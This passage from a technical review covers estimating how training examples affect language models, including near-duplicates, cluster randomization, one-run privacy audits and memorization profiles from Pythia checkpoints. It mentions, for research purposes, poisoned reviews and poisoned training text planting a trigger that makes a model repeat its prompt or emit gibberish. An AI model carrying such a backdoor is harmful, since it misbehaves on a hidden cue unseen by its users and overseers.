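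*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) likewise reports that attribution with a small stand-in model remains effective if its architecture is similar to the large model's. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes more than 20,000 runs that compared data recipes, or ways of selecting and mixing training text. With standard learning rates, recipe rankings from small models could differ considerably from those from large models, and using the top few recipes from the small models could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25. When the small models used much lower learning rates, the rank correlation with the large models exceeded 0.92 for all three architectures. Some apparent differences between model sizes may therefore come from the small model's learning rate.

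## Duplicates, clusters and shared sources

Training examples usually come in related groups. One web page supplies several passages, one user writes hundreds of reviews, and one press release appears on dozens of sites. This structure can cause three separate problems for attribution, which people often group together as "confounding". The first is correlated assignment, where examples tend to enter the training set together, so one can get the credit for another's effect. The second is redundancy, where the model learns the same thing from several examples, so each has only a small effect. The third is that copies can lie outside the pool of examples that the experiment varies, for instance in earlier training data. Only correlated assignment is confounding in the strict sense, and randomly assigning single examples removes only that problem.

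### Passages from the same page

Suppose a web page contains two passages, *a* and *d*. The outcome is 1 when *a* is in the training set and 0 when it is not. Passage *d* has no effect. A researcher has the results of 1,000 training runs, half of them with *a*. Pages were usually included or left out whole, so *d* is present in 90% of the runs with *a* and 10% of the runs without it.

| Runs | Passage *a* | Passage *d* | Outcome |
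|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | In | In | 1 |
| 50 | In | Out | 1 |
| 50 | Out | In | 0 |
| 450 | Out | Out | 0 |

The mean outcome is 0.9 in the runs with *d* and 0.1 in the runs without it. The difference-in-means estimate of *d*'s effect is therefore 0.8, although the true effect is 0.

Regression on both passages gives the right answer, and a formula that Lin and colleagues use in their proof shows why. Predicting *d*'s assignment from *a*'s gives 0.9 in runs with *a* and 0.1 in runs without it. The remainder is the actual assignment minus this prediction. The coefficient of *d* is the covariance of the remainder with the outcome, divided by the variance of the remainder. Among the 500 runs with an outcome of 1, the remainder is 0.1 in 450 and −0.9 in 50, which adds up to zero. The covariance and the coefficient are therefore both zero.

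This estimate is less precise than one from separate coin tosses. The remainder has a variance of 0.09, whereas a separate fair coin toss for *d* would have a variance of 0.25. If the outcomes also contain noise from seeds, the variance of the estimated effect is 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8, times as large, so the researcher needs about 2,800 runs to match the precision of 1,000 runs with separate tosses. If the passages agreed in 99% of runs, the factor would be about 25.

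If *a* and *d* always appear together, coefficients of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 fit every run equally well, so only the sum of the two coefficients is identifiable. LASSO doesn't resolve this, because its penalty is the same for all three pairs.

Correlated assignment also makes it more harmful to leave interactions out of a regression. With independent tosses, a linear regression gives correct average effects even when examples interact, but it can be wrong when assignment is correlated. Suppose the outcome is 1 if a run includes either of two copies of a press release and 0 otherwise, and each copy has its own fair toss. A third document has no effect, but it appears in 90% of the runs with both copies and 10% of the others. A linear regression gives it an effect of about −0.38, because the regression predicts too high an outcome for runs with both copies and the negative coefficient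 partly corrects the error. Comparing only runs that include the same copies gives the true effect of 0.

Separate coin tosses prevent these errors, as long as no later step makes the assignments depend on each other again. A deduplication filter could create that dependence if it ran after the tosses and dropped one copy whenever another was present.

### Near-duplicates in a randomized experiment

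Random assignment gives a correct estimate of each duplicate's effect, but that effect can be tiny. At an inclusion rate of one half, each of ten interchangeable copies has an average effect of 0.002, even if removing all ten would lower the outcome by 1.

Meeus and colleagues included near-duplicates in the data for their 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the language model GPT-Neo. Of the 1,500 question-answer pairs, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 consisted of 100 original pairs and four near-duplicates of each, made by replacing one token of the answer. For each run, a separate coin toss decided whether to include each original and each near-duplicate.

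They measured each record's self-influence, the amount by which training on the record lowers the model's loss on it. They also gave the model the question and compared its answer with the true one using BLEU, which scores text overlap from 0 to 1.

| Records | Self-influence | BLEU | Largest influence divided by second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 | 9.1 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 | 1.3 |

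Self-influence was about a third as large for records with near-duplicates, yet the model reproduced their answers far better. In one case, a model fine-tuned on all the records repeated a passage about the name "Chilean sea bass" almost word for word, though it got the inventor's name and the date wrong. Anyone using self-influence to find the records most likely to leak would therefore rank those with near-duplicates too low. The two rows describe different records, not the same records before and after copying, but both sets were drawn at random from one collection, so the near-duplicates probably explain the difference.

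Near-duplicates seem to have lowered the loss even when the training set already contained another version of the record. If the model could have learned everything about the record from any one version, each version would have helped only when the other four were absent, which happens in one run out of 16. Self-influence would then have been around 0.09, but the measured value was 0.495.

The ratio in the last column can reveal duplicates that nobody planted. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and looked for photographs with a low ratio, leaving out those with small self-influence. For the photograph with the lowest ratio, its influence on itself was 0.6680 and another photograph's influence on it was 0.6681. The two were visibly near-duplicates, and so were the pairs for the five photographs with the next-lowest ratios.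 Six cases don't show how many duplicates the ratio misses, and comparing the images directly would take much less computation. The ratio's advantage is that it depends on what the model learns from the examples rather than on how similar they look.

A passage can differ quite a lot from another and still act as a copy of it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted 100 artificial sequences of about 100 tokens into books and fine-tuned a language model on the books. They tested how often the model's loss distinguished an inserted sequence from an unused one. Guessing would be right for 50% of pairs.

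| What the books contained | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One copy | 59% |
| Ten exact copies | 90% |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 87% |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 68% |

Counting only exact copies can badly understate how often a model has trained on a text. Shilov and colleagues searched The Pile, a large public collection of training text, for repeated sequences. Almost 30% of these sequences also had at least one near-copy that differed by no more than four tokens, and 10% had as many near-copies as exact copies. Filters that remove only long exact repeats can leave such near-copies in place.

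### Copies outside the randomized pool

Most experiments on larger language models begin with a pretrained model and randomize only the fine-tuning data. If *K* is the pretraining data, the average effect of a fine-tuning example is

expected value of U(K + S + i) − U(K + S)

The random assignment is still valid, but *K* is the same in every run. If *K* contains the press release and the model has already learned it, removing one copy from the fine-tuning data has no effect at any inclusion rate, and neither does removing all the copies together. This result is correct for fine-tuning this model, but it doesn't show what the copies would have taught a model that had never trained on the release.

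The answers in the GPT-Neo experiment come from Wikipedia, which was also part of GPT-Neo's pretraining data. Self-influence in this experiment therefore measures the effect of further training on text that pretraining may already have included.

The fine-tuned runs of Lin and colleagues are an extreme case because they started from a model already trained on the whole dataset. A few remaining poisoned examples were usually enough to preserve the learned behaviour, so Lin and colleagues used lower inclusion rates for these runs, from 0.01 to 0.5.

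One remedy is to train from scratch, which is rarely affordable for a large model. Another is to study facts that cannot be in the pretraining data. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open language model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. Any reliable knowledge of these facts must come from the fine-tuning documents.

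This let them vary redundancy without hidden copies. They raised the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50 and tested methods that estimate effects without retraining. For a fact with *N* documents, they measured the share of those documents that appeared in a method's top *N*. The share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions.

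Some loss is reasonable for a method that estimates individual effects, since the model may not need any particular one of 50 documents. But redundancy doesn't explain all of the loss, because Yu and colleagues recovered many of the missing documents by changing how the methods scored each token. Because the facts were invented, the results may not carry over to knowledge that a model learns from many sources during pretraining.

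### Randomizing clusters

A researcher can toss one coin for each cluster, such as all the passages on a page or all the copies of a press release, instead of one for each example. The ten copies with average effects of 0.002 each then become one unit with an effect of 1. Having fewer units also makes the regression easier, and large effects take fewer runs to detect.

When researchers treat a cluster as a single unit, they give up estimating the effect of each member. If a page matters because of one sentence, the experiment measures the effect of the whole page, including the sentences that don't matter.

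Clustering by website keeps passages from the same page together but leaves copies of a press release in many different clusters. Clustering by content unites the copies but separates them from their surrounding text. For ImageNet, Lin and colleagues grouped photographs by web address and put all addresses with fewer than ten photographs into one cluster. This made the experiment manageable but did not guarantee that near-duplicates would be in the same cluster.

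It is also hard to decide where a cluster of copies ends. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and listed the 50-token sequences that each model could complete from the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy of these from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers traced a few of those and found near-duplicates of each in the data.

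They also tried deleting any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence. About 1% of the sequences survived, and these were more often predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A filter this broad also deletes text that shares only a common phrase with a listed sequence.

Even a broad filter can miss text from which a model can learn the same content. Liu and colleagues created up to 2,000 versions of a text that a model had not trained on, replacing about half the tokens in each with random ones. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original text word for word.

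Very small clusters make attribution ambiguous. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) divided photographs of faces into clusters to study an image generator. With many clusters, they were too similar to tell which had the most influence, so the study settled on 12.

### Sampling at two levels

Hierarchical sampling keeps some information about the members of each cluster. In the design of Lin and colleagues, each group enters a run with probability *p1*, and each member of an included group enters with probability *p2*. Two regressions then use the same runs.

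The first regression estimates the effects of whole groups and picks out those that seem to matter. The second includes all the groups again, plus the members of the selected groups. Each of these members gets the value

1 / (p1 × p2) if the run includes it
−1 / (p1 × (1 − p2)) if the run includes its group but leaves it out
0 if the run leaves out its group

A member's value averages 1/*p1* − 1/*p1* = 0 when its group is included and is always 0 when the group is left out. The member's value is therefore uncorrelated with its group's, so the regression can separate the member's effect from the group's.

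Lin and colleagues tested the design on book reviews by 307,159 Amazon users. They sorted the users by the date of their first review into 308 groups of up to 1,000, then poisoned the reviews of 15 users, ten in one group and five in another. With 1,588 trained models, the method found 60% of the poisoned users and flagged almost no one else. With the same number of models, a design that treated all the users as separate units found none of the 15. The two-level analysis was also faster, taking 49 seconds per question instead of 741.

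The test suited the method because all the poison was in two groups. If the 15 users had been spread across 15 groups, each group's effect would have been weaker and the first regression could have missed it. That regression can also miss a group whose members have opposite effects, and the method then never examines those members. Two-level sampling doesn't solve redundancy between groups, because copies in other groups can still make each group look unimportant.

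### Measuring a joint effect

A researcher who already suspects a set of examples, *G*, can remove the whole set and retrain:

Joint effect(G) = U(D) − U(D without G)

Hammoudeh and Lowd call this kind of quantity group influence. Adding up leave-one-out effects can understate it, as with the two copies of the press release. But *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* points out that if a training set has neither of two near-duplicates, adding either one alone would have a large effect, so the sum of their separate effects overstates the effect of adding both.

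*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports an experiment in joint removal. The experimenters fine-tuned a language model in stages and found 177 email addresses that later training text had helped it memorize. For each address, they deleted the text in that stage that overlapped with the person's name, then retrained from the previous checkpoint. Only 10 of the addresses were still memorized. This measures what the overlapping text added in one stage, given what the model had already learned.

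Measuring each joint effect requires a separate retraining, usually over several seeds. The researcher has to choose the set of examples first, and the result depends on that choice. A joint effect of zero may mean that the examples don't matter, or that the researcher overlooked a copy.

### Redundancy and responsibility

A small individual effect means the model would have behaved much the same without the example. The example may still be partly responsible for the behaviour, depending on what "responsible" means.

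On the counterfactual view, an example is responsible only if the outcome would have been different without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and the leave-one-out effect applies it to training data. But the test gives odd results when an outcome has several sufficient causes, which philosophers call overdetermination. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses the example of a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started alone. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test.

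Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation allows a change in the other circumstances first. The match counts as a cause because the fire would have depended on it if there had been no lightning. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this into a degree of responsibility:

1 / (N + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor in question. For one of ten copies, the other nine must go first, so its degree of responsibility is 1/10. This is also its Shapley value. Halpern mentions 1/2 to the power *N* as an alternative, which equals the copy's Banzhaf value.

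The match is exact only because any one copy is enough. If a model needs both of two pages to learn something, removing either prevents the outcome, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, but their Shapley and Banzhaf values are 0.5.

Halpern later changed the definition so that the other circumstances must keep their actual values, as *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains. Under this version, the cause is the whole set of ten copies, and each copy is only part of it, so the newer definition fits well with reporting joint effects. According to *AUDITA* (2026), when adding a factor can never prevent the outcome, a joint cause with *k* + 1 members under the new definition corresponds to *k* + 1 separate causes under the old one, each with responsibility 1/(*k* + 1).

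Both versions distinguish a redundant copy, which changes the outcome in some training sets, from an example that changes it in none. A leave-one-out effect of zero does not distinguish them, but experiments with low inclusion rates can.

Retraining can't always show which copy of a text a model learned from. In an example that Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Most people would say that only Suzy broke the bottle, although Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Likewise, if a model learns a press release from whichever copy comes first, only a record of the training steps can show which copy that was.

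The choice of clusters can also affect which sources appear responsible. Suppose a model learns a false claim if its training set includes at least six of the 11 pages that contain it. One website has eight of these pages and another has three. If the researcher includes or excludes whole websites, the smaller site has no effect, because the model learns the claim whenever the larger site is included and never when it is excluded. If the researcher instead tosses a fair coin for each page, every page, including the three on the smaller site, raises the probability that the model learns the claim by about 0.25 on average.

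Halpern discusses the same problem using the examples of blocks of votes and two factories that pollute a river. For the factories, Halpern suggests choosing the possible treatments according to what each factory could have done. In training, the choice would depend on whether the developer could have left out some of the larger site's pages or only the whole site.

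## Randomized and non-randomized comparisons within one training run

When a model is too expensive to retrain, researchers can run a randomized experiment within a single training run, using passages as the units. They include each of several thousand passages in the training data with probability one half, then compare how well the finished model predicts the included and excluded passages.

The design comes from privacy research, where auditors test how much a training algorithm reveals about its data. Older audits needed hundreds or thousands of training runs. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) used a single run and tossed a coin for each of many test examples, called canaries, to decide whether to include it in the training set. They then scored every canary on the finished model, guessed that the highest-scoring ones had been included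 and the lowest-scoring ones had not, and made no guess about the rest. More correct guesses mean that the algorithm must be leaking more about its data.

### From a membership test to a causal effect

A membership inference attack is a rule for guessing whether a model trained on a given example. It computes a score from the model's output and guesses "yes" if the score is above a threshold. The simplest score is the negative loss, since models usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on. Researchers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a random training example scores higher than a random left-out one, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

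An attack can have a high AUC without any memorization, as the press statements from two administrations showed. Even and colleagues therefore treat the score as the outcome of an experiment and ask how much inclusion changes it. Because the examples share a model, the score of example *i* can depend on every coin toss. Its generalized potential outcomes are

Yi(a1, a2, ..., an)

with a one or a zero for each of the *n* examples. Ten examples give each score 1,024 potential outcomes instead of two. To get back to two, Even and colleagues fix only the example's own assignment and let the other coins fall as they may:

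Yi(1) = Yi(A1, ..., 1, ..., An)
Yi(0) = Yi(A1, ..., 0, ..., An)

The average effect is the expected value of Yi(1) − Yi(0) over examples, the other tosses and the randomness of training. The estimate is the mean score of the included examples minus that of the excluded ones.

Suppose 1,000 press releases each appear on two pages, and a separate fair coin toss decides whether each of the 2,000 pages enters the training set. A page's score is the probability that the model completes its release, which is 0.8 if the model trained on at least one of the two pages and 0.1 otherwise. Every included page scores 0.8. An excluded page scores 0.8 if the other page is in the training set and 0.1 if not, which averages 0.45. The difference of 0.35 is the correct average effect of adding one page at an inclusion rate of one half, so interference has not biased the estimate. But adding both pages of a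 release would raise the score by 0.7, and tossing one coin per release would have measured that effect instead.

### Why stability matters

Interference is harmless here because each page affects only one other. If we add a page so disruptive that the model memorizes no releases when it trains on that page, the average effect falls to about 0.175, but a single run gives about 0 or about 0.35, depending on the coin flip that decides whether the page is included. Adding more releases would not help, because they would all depend on that same flip. The estimate is therefore not consistent, meaning that it does not approach the true value as the number of units grows.

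Algorithmic stability rules this out by limiting how far one training example can change the model's behaviour on others. Even and colleagues use two conditions, for losses between 0 and 1:

- Error stability: replacing one training example changes the expected loss on a new example by at most α.
- Uniform training stability: replacing one training example changes the loss on any other training example by at most β.

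With high probability, the error of the one-run estimate is then at most a constant times

√(1/n) + α√n + β√n

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which a trial with many runs also has. The second arises because each toss can shift the left-out group's mean by about α. These shifts are random and partly cancel, so *n* of them add up to roughly α√*n* rather than α*n*. The third term is the same effect in the trained-on group, with β in place of α. The estimate is consistent if α and β shrink faster than 1/√*n*.

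For regularized models with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, α is about one divided by the total number of training examples. With 10,000 coin tosses and a million training examples, α√n is about 0.0001, far below the sampling error of 0.01. If α were 0.01, α√n would be 1 and the bound would be useless.

Neural networks can have a similarly small α under some conditions, such as when training is stopped early. The β condition is harder to check. It holds with β = 0 if the model fits every training example perfectly, as many image classifiers nearly do. A language model trained on most passages only once is far from a perfect fit, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless the training is stable for some other reason.

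Even and colleagues compared a one-run design with a many-run design on synthetic data, using two kinds of linear regression. For the many-run design, they trained 400 models, half of them with one extra example. For ridge regression, which penalizes large parameters, the AUC was 0.561 with both designs. For an algorithm that adds noise to protect privacy, it was 0.504 with many runs and 0.503 with one. Both algorithms satisfy the stability conditions, so the agreement supports the theorem but is weak evidence about language models.

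Experimenters can also reduce interference by choosing examples that disturb one another less. Xiang, Wang and Wang show in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) that one run can be enough to audit a simple noise-adding algorithm if its output has at least as many dimensions as there are canaries. Each canary can then have a dimension to itself. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, derive a related condition for least-squares regression. If x1 and x2 are the input features of two canaries, including the first changes the loss on the second by

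γ × x1ᵀ K⁻¹ x2

where K depends on the features of the other training examples and γ is a number that depends on the canaries and the fitted model. The change is zero if the two sets of features are at right angles, in the geometry that K defines. Similar canaries therefore tend to interfere most.

Dagréou and colleagues look for canaries whose scores depend much more on their own inclusion than on any other canary's. On image classifiers, these canaries detected more leakage than earlier ones built for one-run audits. However, the average effect of inclusion on such unusual examples is a poor guide to its effect on ordinary data.

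### A finished model without coin tosses

Without random assignment, the comparison is an observational study, and Even and colleagues have to correct for differences between the two groups in date, topic or style.

The correction starts from the propensity score π, the probability that a document with given features belongs to the trained-on group. In practice, a classifier estimates it by learning to tell the two groups apart. Each left-out document then gets the weight

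π / (1 − π)

so documents that resemble the trained-on ones count for more.

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, 90% of the training images were clean and 10% had added noise, while the left-out images had the opposite mix. With groups of equal size, π is 0.9 for a clean image, so a clean left-out image gets a weight of 9 and a noisy one gets 1/9. The weighted left-out group is then 90% clean, like the training set.

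Suppose the loss on a left-out image averages 0.5 if it is clean and 1.5 if it is noisy, and training on an image lowers its loss by 0.2. The average loss is 0.4 for the training images and 1.4 for the left-out ones, which would suggest an effect of 1.0. Weighting lowers the left-out average to 0.6 and gives the correct effect of 0.2, but it makes the estimate less precise. The clean images, a tenth of those left out, now have nine tenths of the weight, so 1,000 left-out images give only about as much precision as 120 unweighted ones.

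The reference column below gives the AUC when both groups came from the same distribution:

| Model | Reference | Unadjusted | Adjusted, true π | Adjusted, estimated π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.561 | 0.669 | 0.562 | 0.595 |
| Noise-adding regression | 0.503 | 0.616 | 0.503 | 0.512 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.65 | 0.72 | not reported | 0.63 |

For CIFAR-10, the paper's appendix gives 0.75 before adjustment and 0.66 after. The correction is almost exact with the true propensity scores, but with estimated ones it left nearly a third of the bias in the ridge regression result. A common safeguard is to add a second model that predicts a left-out document's score from its features. The combined estimate is consistent if either this model or the propensity model is right.

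Even and colleagues also tested Pythia-12b, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, on six collections of text. For scientific preprints, computer code and medical papers, the trained-on and left-out texts were easy to tell apart, and adjustment removed most of the apparent memorization. The two groups differed less for Hacker News, Wikipedia and general web pages, and the adjustments were smaller.

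No randomized comparison exists for these six collections, so the right answers are unknown. The code collection had only 268 left-out documents, and each test used a fifth of them, or about 54. If few of those resemble the trained-on code, an adjusted AUC near 0.5 could mean either that the model memorized little or that the groups barely overlap. The experiment with press statement titles is better evidence for the method, because titles held back at random provided an answer to check its results against. Even a perfect propensity score corrects only for the features the classifier uses, and it does not correct for interference.

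### Randomizing the dose

An experimenter can randomize how often an example appears, as well as whether it appears. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with language models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They took book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts, and randomly assigned most of them to appear in the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They assigned fewer texts to the higher counts, which kept the inserted text to 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus.

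The researchers first removed 7,540 documents that matched the texts they planned to insert, because a text they never insert is a poor control if the model can learn it from a copy elsewhere in the training data. They also trained matching models without any insertions.

The models memorized a text less well from the same number of copies when the rest of the corpus was larger. They could also forget texts that appeared only early in training. An average effect from one run is therefore specific to that run's corpus size and the timing of its insertions. To check whether the groups of insertions interfered with each other, Wei and colleagues trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, one with only the copyright insertions, one with only the privacy insertions and one with only the test questions. Such a check requires extra runs, but they can be much smaller than the main one.

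### Ten experiments in one run

One training run can also include several unrelated experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. This took 15 days on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Ten experiments together changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. The baseline was the original model, which started from the same weights and trained on the same batches, except for the data the experiments changed.

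Five of the experiments repeated earlier work:

| Earlier finding | Result in the shared run |
|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data inflate scores, more so with repetition | About 1 percentage point with 4 copies, 19 with 144 |
| Adding a rare token to a text makes it easier to detect than adding other tokens | Same order: rare tokens, then tokens the model finds unlikely, then random ones |
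| Models can complete passages that researchers deleted from the data | 74.4% of the 1,000 deleted passages |
| Poisoned text can plant a trigger that makes a model repeat its prompt or write gibberish | Both triggers worked, with 0.1% and 0.01% of the data |
| Training on a batch lowers its loss sharply, but most of the gain soon fades | Same pattern |

Three experiments were new. In one, 500,000 synthetic arithmetic problems made up 0.09% of the data and raised accuracy on five-step problems from 5.8% to 51.5%. In another, an algorithm adjusted the number of texts about invented facts every 1,000 steps, based on how well the model had learned the facts. The finished model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. The third showed that adding noise to some training inputs had a detectable effect on the model. Bordt and Pawelczyk report no evaluation for the remaining two experiments.

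The contamination experiment compares inserted test questions with 10,000 held-back ones on the same model, while the arithmetic experiment compares a model trained with all ten experiments to a baseline trained with none of them. The gain of about 46 points is therefore the effect of all ten together, and crediting it to the arithmetic problems assumes that the other nine experiments did not contribute to it.

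Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if each one's outcome has the same distribution regardless of which others are in the run. This is the no-interference assumption with whole experiments as the units. To test it, they continued training a partly trained baseline model for 100 steps, replacing about 1% of the data with data from one experiment, and then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They did this for each experiment separately and once with all of them together.

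They first tried the test on ten standard benchmarks, where they expected interactions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect interference. They found no significant effects between their own experiments, and the result was the same with models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

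A hundred-step test may miss interactions that build up over the 100,000 steps of the full run. It could also miss small effects, since arithmetic accuracy in the larger models varied by about a point even without an intervention. The test could not cover the deleted passages, because the partly trained model had already trained on them. Two other experiments could have interfered with the deletion by putting those passages back, since they inserted extra text from the same source as the original data. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore searched all the inserted data for the deleted passages.

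The five replications are reassuring, but they test independence only loosely. They can show that an effect survives in a shared run, but not that its size is unchanged, because the earlier results came from other models and the numbers would differ even without interference. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that models completed up to 40% of deleted sequences, not 74.4%.

The experiments did little harm to the model overall. The loss on new text rose from 2.6088 to 2.6100, and accuracy on 10,000 held-out test questions fell from 55.51% to 55.15%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two experiments could still affect each other without changing these averages.

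### What one run cannot recover

A one-run experiment needs only one model, which the developer may be training anyway, but it cannot reveal the effects of individual examples, however many passages it uses. Suppose half the included passages score 0 and half score 1, and the same is true of the excluded passages. Inclusion may have changed nothing, or it may have raised half the scores and lowered the rest. The researcher can still estimate average effects for groups of passages, such as those with rare names.

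A researcher also can't use one run to determine which passages caused a behaviour that no inserted group was designed to affect, such as repeating a particular false claim, because the run measures that behaviour only once. To study false claims in one run, the researcher could invent many of them, add a random half to the training data, and ask the model about every claim. This would estimate how readily the model picks up such claims, but it wouldn't identify where the model learned a false claim that was already in the data.

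Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) prove in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that one-run audits can miss even very large effects. One of their examples is an algorithm that outputs only whether a sum of ones and zeros is odd or even. If each one or zero records whether a coin toss included an example, then including any example flips the output. It flips from odd to even as often as from even to odd, so the average effect is zero, and an auditor who doesn't know the other tosses can't do better than guessing. If the auditor held the other examples fixed, two runs would reveal the effect.

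Their other examples involve rare leaks. An algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen training example fully exposes one person's data, but the average exposure across thousands of people is close to zero. An algorithm that occasionally publishes its whole training set usually looks safe in a single run. One-run estimates are therefore much better for measuring typical memorization than for ruling out serious harm to a few people.

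For measuring typical memorization, the compute saved by using a single run usually justifies the assumptions if the insertions are a small share of the data and a single coin toss decides whether each group of near-copies is included. A second run with new tosses, perhaps on a smaller model, would be a useful check. If the two estimates differ by much more than sampling error, either the examples interfere strongly or the result depends on the seed, and one run is not enough.

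## What existing models and training corpora can show

Developers of most language models don't randomize which passages to include in the training data, but they usually shuffle the order, so chance determines when the model trains on each passage. If they also saved checkpoints (copies of the model at various steps), a researcher can measure how well the model predicted a passage before and after training on it. Economists call this a natural experiment, meaning that something other than a researcher assigned the treatments in a nearly random way.

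### Memorization profiles

Lesci and colleagues use the shuffle to estimate memorization in models that other people trained. For a passage that the algorithm uses at step *g*, let Y(*c*, *g*) be its log-likelihood at checkpoint *c*, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Y(*c*, never) is what the log-likelihood would be if the algorithm had never used the passage. The average memorization of the passages used at step *g* is

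M(g, c) = average of Y(c, g) − Y(c, never)

The memorization profile is the table of these averages for every *g* and *c*. Each row covers one batch. Its entries are zero before step *g*, then show how much the model learned from the batch immediately and how much of that remained at each later checkpoint.

Nobody can observe the second term. The simplest substitute is the average for held-out passages at the same checkpoint:

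Difference(g, c) = batch mean at c − held-out mean at c

This estimate is unbiased if both groups are random draws from the same collection. They often aren't quite, for instance because developers removed duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data. The **difference-in-differences** estimator therefore subtracts any gap that existed before the model trained on the batch:

DiD(g, c) = change in batch mean − change in held-out mean

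Both changes run from the checkpoint just before step *g* to checkpoint *c*. With invented log-likelihoods:

| | Just before step *g* | At checkpoint *c* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | −100 | −90 | 10 |
| Held-out passages | −104 | −99 | 5 |
| Gap | 4 | 9 | 5 |

The difference estimator gives 9, but 4 of that was there before the model had trained on the batch. Difference-in-differences gives 5.

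This relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that without training on the batch, the batch's mean would have risen by the same 5 as the held-out mean. The two groups can differ in difficulty as long as they would have improved at the same pace. The assumption fails if, say, the held-out passages contain more code and the model is getting better at code at that point. Leftover duplicates are also a problem, because a held-out passage with a copy in the training data improves when the algorithm reaches that copy, which makes the batch's gain look too small.

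The other assumption, *no anticipation*, is that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. This is safe here because the earlier steps of a run don't depend on later batches, but it can fail in economics, where people may change their behaviour once they hear a policy is coming.

Subtracting the earlier measurement also removes noise. If all the measurements have the same variance and a passage's log-likelihoods before and after have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the simple difference, or one fifth of it when ρ is 0.9.

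### Size, learning rate and order in Pythia

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to six models from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data in the same order. The six ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Because the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, the researchers had to treat all the passages used between two checkpoints, about a million, as one group. They sampled 100 passages from each group and 2,000 held-out passages.

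Larger models memorized more and retained it for longer. The smallest model showed some memorization immediately after training on a passage, but none was detectable at later checkpoints. In the other models, memorization faded and then levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the passage. The memorization profile of a model with 410 million parameters predicted that of the largest model well, and better than the profiles of the two smallest models did.

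Immediate memorization was strongest early in training and followed the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. By the end of the first pass through the data, the pattern had reversed. Memorization was strongest for the last groups of passages, and many groups had left no detectable trace. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates early in training overwrite what the model has just learned, while small updates near the end leave it in place. These runs can't properly test that explanation, because the last groups had both the lowest learning rates and the fewest later steps in which forgetting could occur. Separating the two effects would take runs with a different learning-rate schedule.

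Pythia's developers had found that a passage's position in the training order made no difference to memorization. Lesci and colleagues suspect that their own results differ because the two studies used different measures and statistical methods. When they replaced log-likelihood with a coarser measure, the share of tokens predicted correctly, they missed most of the immediate memorization in the 410-million-parameter model. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, cites later work by Kuditipudi and colleagues as further evidence that models memorize more of the data they see late in training.

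### One model, many passages

Unlike studies with many runs, which describe a training procedure, a memorization profile describes one particular model. But it gives only averages over passages. The mean over held-out passages can estimate how the model would have performed on a whole batch if it had not trained on it, but not how it would have performed on any single passage.

Measuring the effect of one passage still takes a second training run. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this with 124-million-parameter language models trained from scratch. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in a batch with one containing a 194-token passage. They used two passages of fluent prose and eight seeds. Models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until that step. To isolate the passage's effect from that of the rest of the inserted sequence, they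 compared the model trained on it with the model trained on the other passage.

Fifty steps later, training on a passage had lowered the loss on it by 0.039 for one passage and 0.044 for the other, with the same sign at all eight seeds. At the end of training, the test detected no effect for either. For the first passage, it could have detected an effect of 0.025, so the null result is evidence that the effect had faded. For the second, the smallest detectable effect was 0.079, so the test could have missed the original effect even if none of it had faded. The fading fits the Pythia result that passages from early in training usually leave little trace. It also shows that the measured effect depends heavily on when one measures the loss.

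### Cutoffs and publication dates

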